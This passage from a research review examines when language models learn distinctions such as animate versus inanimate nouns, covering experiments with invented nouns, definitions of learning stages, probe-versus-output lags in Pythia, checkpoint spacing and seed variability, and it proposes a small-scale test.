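They trained a language model with 68 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, the collection of children's stories that Zhao and Thrampoulidis also used. At regular intervals they inserted text about valins, an invented social group whose members are poor, and pezzdens, invented objects that are fast. No other text mentions valins or pezzdens, so the experimenters controlled everything the model could learn about them.

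Each version of the training set expressed these facts differently. One repeated the plain statement. Another described individual members with unrelated details, and a third contained only exceptions, such as a pezzden that isn't fast. A fourth gave circumstances that make the property more or less likely. For example, a broken engine makes an aeroplane less likely to be fast. Two more combined all of these, either in random order or from easy to hard.

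The test compared the probability that models assigned to the property in different contexts. A model with flexible knowledge should assign "fast" the highest probability after a context that supports it. The probability should be lower after the bare noun or an irrelevant detail, and about the same for both. It should be lower still after a context that weakens the link, and lowest after one that contradicts it. The table gives the share of comparisons between neighbouring steps in this order that each model got right, and the share for irrelevant details alone.

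| Text about the invented kinds | All comparisons | Irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Mixture from easy to hard | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Relevant circumstances | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Plain repetition | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Individual members | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Exceptions | about 0.40 | 0.17 |

The random mixture gave the best overall result, though only by a small margin. Plain repetition produced a rigid association, in which the model kept the property when a detail was irrelevant, but a supporting context raised the property's probability in only 3 per cent of comparisons. Training on relevant circumstances increased that figure to 62 per cent but made the model less reliable when a detail was irrelevant. All the models nearly always failed to distinguish a context that weakens the property from one that contradicts it, which kept the overall scores close to chance.

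Mun and colleagues also tested fully trained Pythia and OLMo 3 models on 199 real pairs, such as lemons and yellow. Plain statements in the training text again tended to accompany less flexible knowledge, but the correlations were weak and mostly not significant. Some of OLMo 3's best results were for tools, such as learning that scissors and sledgehammers are dangerous. Its training text often linked the danger to particular circumstances, which may have helped.

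If an experiment inserts only sentences like "The valin decided" into the training text, the model might memorise pairs of words instead of learning that the invented noun "valin" belongs to the category of animate things. The inserted sentences should therefore vary, and the test should include verbs that the model has never encountered with that noun. If a model has learned that valins decide and speak, and also predicts that they remember, it has probably connected them with other animate things.

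*LECAT* doesn't report when its models learned anything, because it averages the scores over the last quarter of training. But the researchers evaluated the models every 100 steps in that period, and similar evaluations from the start of training could date a split between agents and objects much more precisely than Pythia's public checkpoints can.

To test whether models learn broad distinctions first, experimenters could invent four kinds of noun, two animate and two inanimate, with several words in each. Some contexts would suit both animate kinds, and others would suit only one. If the contexts made the animate/inanimate mode three times as strong as the modes that separate the two kinds within each group, the linear theory predicts that the broad split would take a little more than a third as long to learn as the finer ones. A second version could make the finer modes three times as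 strong as the broad one, which should reverse the order.

If the order reversed, the statistics of the text would explain it. If the model separated animate from inanimate nouns first in both versions, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps what the model had learned about real people and objects from the surrounding stories. Experimenters could check this by replacing the stories with text that mentions neither people nor objects.

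The same design could test agency if every invented noun appeared equally often as the one who acts and as the thing somebody uses, so that its usual contexts would not predict its role. Frequent checkpoints would show whether the model began to identify roles in new sentences before or after it separated animate nouns from inanimate ones.

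## Whether a stage can be measured

Even a test with invented nouns needs a rule for deciding from the test results when in training a network learned a distinction. Researchers use several rules, and the choice can change the estimated time, which of two distinctions seems to come first, or whether there appears to be a stage at all.

### Definitions of onset and stage

Suppose a researcher scores a network at each checkpoint, for example by how accurately a probe sorts nouns into animate and inanimate. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the score reaches a stated threshold and then stays above it. If the previous checkpoint was at step 256, an onset of step 512 means the lasting rise happened after step 256 and by step 512.

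The three-checkpoint rule in *Learning to Read Out* guards against chance gains. The study's smallest categories had only about 7 tokens each in the test set, so recognising one more token raises balanced accuracy by 7 points, more than the required 5-point gain.

A distinction that appears at three checkpoints may not last. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict numbers generated by hidden linear rules. When the training set contained an intermediate number of rules, the network first approached a general method that also worked for new rules, then replaced it with one specialised for the rules it had trained on, so its error on new rules fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which simplicity matters more early in training and accuracy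 more later. A general distinction between animate and inanimate nouns could similarly give way to separate knowledge about each noun, so researchers should follow the score to the end of training.

A stage is a short period of fast change between longer periods of little change. It needs more evidence than an onset, because even a score that rises at a constant speed crosses a threshold at some point. Four conditions seem reasonable:

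1. The score changes faster during the period than before or after it.
2. At least two different measurements change during the period, such as a probe's accuracy and the distances between groups of nouns.
3. The effect is larger than in a null model, a version of the data in which shuffling has removed any real effect.
4. The change happens at about the same time when researchers train the network again with different random starting weights and a different order of text.

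Whether a change looks fast also depends on the time axis. A linear network without a hidden layer learns fastest at the very start and slows down steadily, so it has no stage. But its progress curve starts flat, rises steeply and levels off when plotted against the logarithm of the training step. Since researchers often use a logarithmic axis, they should check that a stage is also visible on a linear one.

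Different measurements can give different end points for the same change. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by tracking both accuracy on verb agreement and the similarity of hidden states between checkpoints. In OLMo-1B, accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the hidden states kept changing until the end of training at 3 trillion.

### When the readout lags

In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could detect subject-verb agreement before the model's own predictions reflected it. He and colleagues found the same lag in Pythia-1B, but not in every task. In the agreement task, the model had to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where chance is 50%.

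| Model and task | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Probe, step 2000 | Model, step 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, verb agreement | 97 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verb agreement | 93 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 63 | 48 | 85 | 90 |

A model chooses "are" if

h · (w_are − w_is) > 0

where h is the hidden state and the two w's are rows of the readout. The probe can use any direction in the hidden state, but the model can use only the difference between these two rows. If singular and plural subjects differ along a direction at right angles to it, the probe succeeds while the model guesses.

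The task with "herself" and "himself" is the closest of the three to animacy, because it depends on what kind of person a noun names. On that task the probe and the model improved together, though the model's score also includes some items about number, such as "themselves". So a long lag for verb agreement doesn't imply a long lag for animacy.

The gap could close because the hidden state changes, because the readout changes, or both. Between two checkpoints, the change in a word's score is

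Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

To separate these causes, He and colleagues scored hidden states from one checkpoint with the readout from another, which they call a readout swap. On Wikipedia text, using Pythia-1B's readout from step 1000 lowered the loss by 1.50 for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 for those from step 512. This suggests that the readout was lagging behind the hidden states. But only 2.3 per cent of the predictions were for English text, although Pythia trained mostly on English. For English alone, the best swap lowered the loss by only about 0.05 at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512.

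A slow readout also can't fully explain the delay in verb agreement. At step 512, none of the readouts from other intermediate checkpoints could choose the right verb better than chance from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states. The hidden states had to change before those readouts could use the information. In Pythia-1B at step 1000, using the final readout raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 per cent. But accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the researchers rotated the final readout to match the original one as closely as possible, so the gain depended on how the two readouts were oriented.

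He and colleagues also looked for the period when the readout as a whole changes most. They combined six measurements, such as how much each dictionary feature strengthens or weakens and how far its direction rotates. To estimate how often the changes would coincide by chance, they shifted each measurement's curve in time by a random amount, which keeps its shape but breaks any alignment with the others. In all three Pythia models, the changes coincided most between steps 512 and 1,621, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. None of 200 shifted versions matched this in the two smaller models, and about 4 per cent did in Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo-2-7B, the changes coincided most 1 to 3 per cent of the way through the main training phase, but 12 per cent of the shifted versions matched this.

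This is good evidence that Pythia's readout reorganises early, but not that the reorganisation starts and ends abruptly. The method considered only periods whose last step was about 3.2 times their first, so the length of the period is not a finding. The measurements also cover every token, so the change could have little to do with animacy.

To test whether the readout's own learning speed affects the dates, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights on the same text, changing only the readout's learning rate.

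| Readout's learning rate | Step at which the median feature peaked | Step at which features changed most | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 | 2048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | 1024 (2048 in one of three analyses) | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 512 | 3.37 |

A 16-fold difference in the learning rate moved both dates by a factor of about four, with almost no effect on the final loss. It also affected when the models' outputs caught up with a probe for how common the next word would be, which happened by step 2048 in the slowest version and by step 1024 in the others. Each setting had only one training run. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, because the readout contains about 42 per cent of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. Still, a date taken from a model's outputs depends partly on its training settings as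 well as the text it learned from.

### Scores that create or hide a jump

An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model passes an animacy test only if it gets all four sentences right, and its chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. If the four results are independent, the pass rate rises from 0.06 to 0.24 during the first half of this improvement and from 0.24 to 0.66 during the second, so most of the measured progress comes late.

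Schaeffer and colleagues argue that scores like this explain the sudden abilities reported in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts this explanation in only some cases, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures, such as the loss on individual examples. Log probabilities are therefore better than counts of right and wrong answers for determining when a network learns animacy.

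A sharp change in a total score can also come from parts that change smoothly. The same review describes work by Singh and colleagues on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Many heads improved gradually, and their combined effect produced the abrupt improvement. Conversely, a smooth overall loss can hide sudden changes in small groups of examples.

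### Untrained networks and word frequency

Some probes succeed before training has begun. A study by He and colleagues used prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", in which the probe had to tell whether the recipient was the first or second person named. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time on these prompts and 86 per cent of the time on questions about which of two numbers is larger. Random weights preserve some information about the identity and order of words, and a probe can use both.

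Giver and recipient are roles in an event, so the point at which a model learns them matters for agency. A researcher who used a threshold of 90 per cent would conclude that the model learned these roles at step 0, because the probe already scores that high on the untrained network. An onset should therefore require a clear gain over that score.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used a stricter comparison. They penalised probes for complexity and measured how compactly each probe could encode the correct labels, compared with a probe on the untrained network. This gives less credit to a probe that gets the labels right only through a complicated rule.

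Word frequency can distort a model's outputs as well as a probe's score. Early in training, language models predict largely from how common each word is. If "woman" is more common than "stone" in the training text, the model may prefer "woman" after "She greeted the" without having learned anything about either. The preference for the common word cancels out if the researcher compares the same two nouns in two contexts:

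D = log [p(woman | A) / p(stone | A)] − log [p(woman | B) / p(stone | B)]

Context A calls for a person and context B for an object. If a model has learned only that "woman" is five times as common as "stone", both logarithms are log 5 and D is 0. The two groups of nouns still need matching frequencies, because the model is trained on common words more often and may learn their properties sooner.

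### Why checkpoints can hide the order

In the worked example from the linear theory, the animate/inanimate mode has a strength of 3 and the finer modes have a strength of 1. The finer modes take 2.6 times as long to reach half strength. If checkpoints doubled in step number, such as 128, 256 and 512, at least one would always fall between two events that far apart.

But that ratio assumes a constant learning rate. In Pythia, the learning rate rises linearly from zero during a warm-up period that ends at step 1430. All the word categories in Pythia-160M and most of those in Pythia-1B became detectable before then.

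If the learning rate at step n is k × n, the total learning up to that step is approximately

k (1 + 2 + … + n) ≈ k n² / 2

A distinction that needs 2.6 times as much learning therefore needs only √2.6, or about 1.6, times as many steps. If the animate/inanimate mode reached half strength at step 300, the finer modes would do so at about step 480. Both steps fall between the checkpoints at 256 and 512, so all of these modes would get an onset of 512.

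Two events whose steps differ by a factor of 1.6 would fall between the same two checkpoints about 31 per cent of the time, if their position relative to the checkpoints is random on a logarithmic scale. With strengths of 3 and 2, the steps would differ by a factor of only 1.2, and the events would fall between the same two checkpoints 74 per cent of the time.

The pause that would mark the end of a stage is even easier to miss. In the example, the animate/inanimate mode reaches 90 per cent of its strength at 1.70 τ, and the finer modes reach 10 per cent of theirs at 2.35 τ. During a warm-up, the step number at the end of this pause would be only 1.18 times the step number at the start. If each checkpoint came at double the step number of the one before, one would fall within the pause less than a quarter of the time.

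This calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but Pythia's developers used a version of Adam, so the ratio of 2.6 may not apply. The square-root relation is probably more robust, because it holds whenever progress depends only on the sum of the learning rates so far.

He and colleagues halved the warm-up in one of their small models and found no change in when the features peaked. This is consistent with the calculation. Halving the warm-up should make early events happen about 1.4 times sooner, and a shift of that size could easily fall between their checkpoints, each of which came at roughly twice the step number of the one before.

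### Stages in small transformers

The clearest evidence that a transformer can learn in coarse-to-fine stages comes from an artificial task. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a network with about 2 million parameters on a game in which potions change the features of stones. Each version of the game uses eight of 108 possible stones, arranged like the corners of a cube, and a potion turns a stone into the one at a neighboring corner. The researchers withheld every example of one pair of opposite potions, so the remaining examples linked stones only within two separate faces of four. They then had the network predict what one of the withheld potions would do.

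They divided the accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = P(one of the eight stones) × P(correct face, given one of the eight) × P(correct stone, given the correct face)

| Epochs | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 20 to 100 | The answer is one of the eight stones in this version |
| 100 to 240 | Which stone it is, if the face is correct |
| 220 to 320 | Which face it is on |

Choosing randomly among the eight stones gives an accuracy of 1 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5 per cent. Once the network can identify the stone on a given face but can't identify the face, accuracy should be about 50 per cent. The plateaus in total accuracy thus correspond to skills the network still lacks.

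Only the start of this sequence runs from broad to narrow. The network narrowed 108 stones to eight, but then learned to pick the right stone on a face before it learned to pick the face. Saha and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Each stone has a reward value, and neighbouring stones always have neighbouring values, so the network could find the starting stone's neighbours without working out the cube. Two of the three neighbours are on the wrong face, and the network did temporarily choose the right face less often than chance. When the researchers hid all the reward values from the trained network, its accuracy fell below 10 per cent. As in the linear theory, the order depended on the cues in the data as well as on how broad each distinction was.

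Saha and colleagues also found that freezing certain layers at certain times during training delayed later stages. This is evidence that the stages reflect changes inside the network and not just the way the researchers scored its answers. The pattern appeared with three different sets of starting weights. But the training set had only about 1,400 versions of the game, and the network trained on it for up to 1,000 epochs. Language models train on far more varied text, most of it only once or a few times, so their stages may overlap much more.

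Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in a small language model without choosing skills in advance. They estimated the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex the network's current solution is. Consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the current one. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

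V ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so a higher λ means that fewer small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

In one study, researchers trained a model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. They treated each plateau in the curve of λ as a boundary between stages, then looked for changes in what the model did.

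| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicting the next word from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Using word position and common phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forming heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forming induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change identified |

Other training runs divided in a similar way. But Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to appear as separate stages in λ, and learning animacy may be too small a change. They also located the plateaus on a logarithmic time axis and, after training was over, matched them to changes in behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition.

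The early reliance on pairs of neighbouring words fits the expectation that a network learns kinds before roles. A pair such as "woman decided" carries information about animacy but is seldom enough to determine who did what to whom.

### What repeats across training runs

A single training run can't show whether the time at which a stage occurs is typical. van der Wal and colleagues therefore released ten runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints and a different random seed, which determines the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches.

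To look for phases, they fitted a hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states, here five. The table gives the average step, in thousands, at which runs changed state, with the standard deviation across seeds. It leaves out two unstable runs of the largest model.

| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
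| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The dates were consistent in the smaller models but varied widely in the largest. The two unstable runs had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher who had only one of those runs could get badly unrepresentative dates.

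Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, names of entities and topics, but not animacy. The scores began to improve around step 1000 and mostly levelled off by around step 10,000, with similar curves across random seeds and model sizes.

A stage must appear across seeds, but this agreement doesn't show what caused it. The runs of each size used the same learning-rate schedule, so a change caused by the schedule would also appear in every seed. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the speed at which the probes' directions changed roughly followed the schedule, with a peak around step 2000, soon after the warm-up. To attribute a stage's timing to the training text, a researcher must therefore vary the schedule as well as the seed.

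Agreement between runs can even be highest when the models have learned little. On multiple-choice questions, it peaked around step 1000 and then fell. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all gave the same wrong answers at first.

### A feasible test

These problems can be solved with a modest amount of computing. Each of He and colleagues' 31-million-parameter models took about 21 hours to train for 4,769 steps on one graphics card. Stopping at step 2,048 would take about 9 hours, so ten runs with different seeds would take about 90 hours. Saving a checkpoint each time the step number grows by a tenth would give 38 checkpoints between steps 64 and 2,048, instead of the 6 from doubling, which is enough to place at least one in the short quiet period from the worked example. If the small models learn the distinctions after step 2,048, the runs can continue.

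At each checkpoint, the researcher would train the three noun-only probes proposed earlier (animate or inanimate, person or animal, tool or other object) on both the hidden states and the rows of the readout. The groups of nouns should match in length as well as frequency. The researcher would also compare each probe's score with the scores from the untrained network and from randomly relabelled nouns.

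There may be only a few dozen suitable words for tools, so a single noun could shift the accuracy by several percentage points. Each noun should therefore be in the test set in turn, together with all its other forms.

The experiment would score the model's outputs at the same checkpoints, using D for each contrast. If a probe succeeded before D rose, readout swaps could show whether the hidden states or the readout caused the delay. Reporting the whole curve and the dates at several thresholds would show whether the order depends on the threshold.

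Before training, the researcher would calculate the strength of each contrast from the corpus and publish the predicted order. The most informative contrasts are those whose order by breadth differs from their order by strength, as would happen if "man" versus "woman" were stronger in the text than people versus tools.

If researchers predict the order in advance, ten runs are enough for a simple statistical test. If two distinctions were equally likely to come first in each run, nine or more of the ten runs would match the prediction only about 1 per cent of the time. Such a result would establish the order, but a stage would also have to meet the four conditions above.

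A second set of runs with a shorter warm-up, and a third with a different learning rate for the readout, would show whether the step at which each distinction appears depends on the training settings. If the steps changed but the distinctions still appeared in the same order, the training text would more plausibly explain the order than any particular step number.

A researcher could test agency on the same checkpoints, using the sentences about the guard, the robot and the baton. The researcher would train the probe on some sentence constructions and test it on others, again with the untrained network as the baseline.
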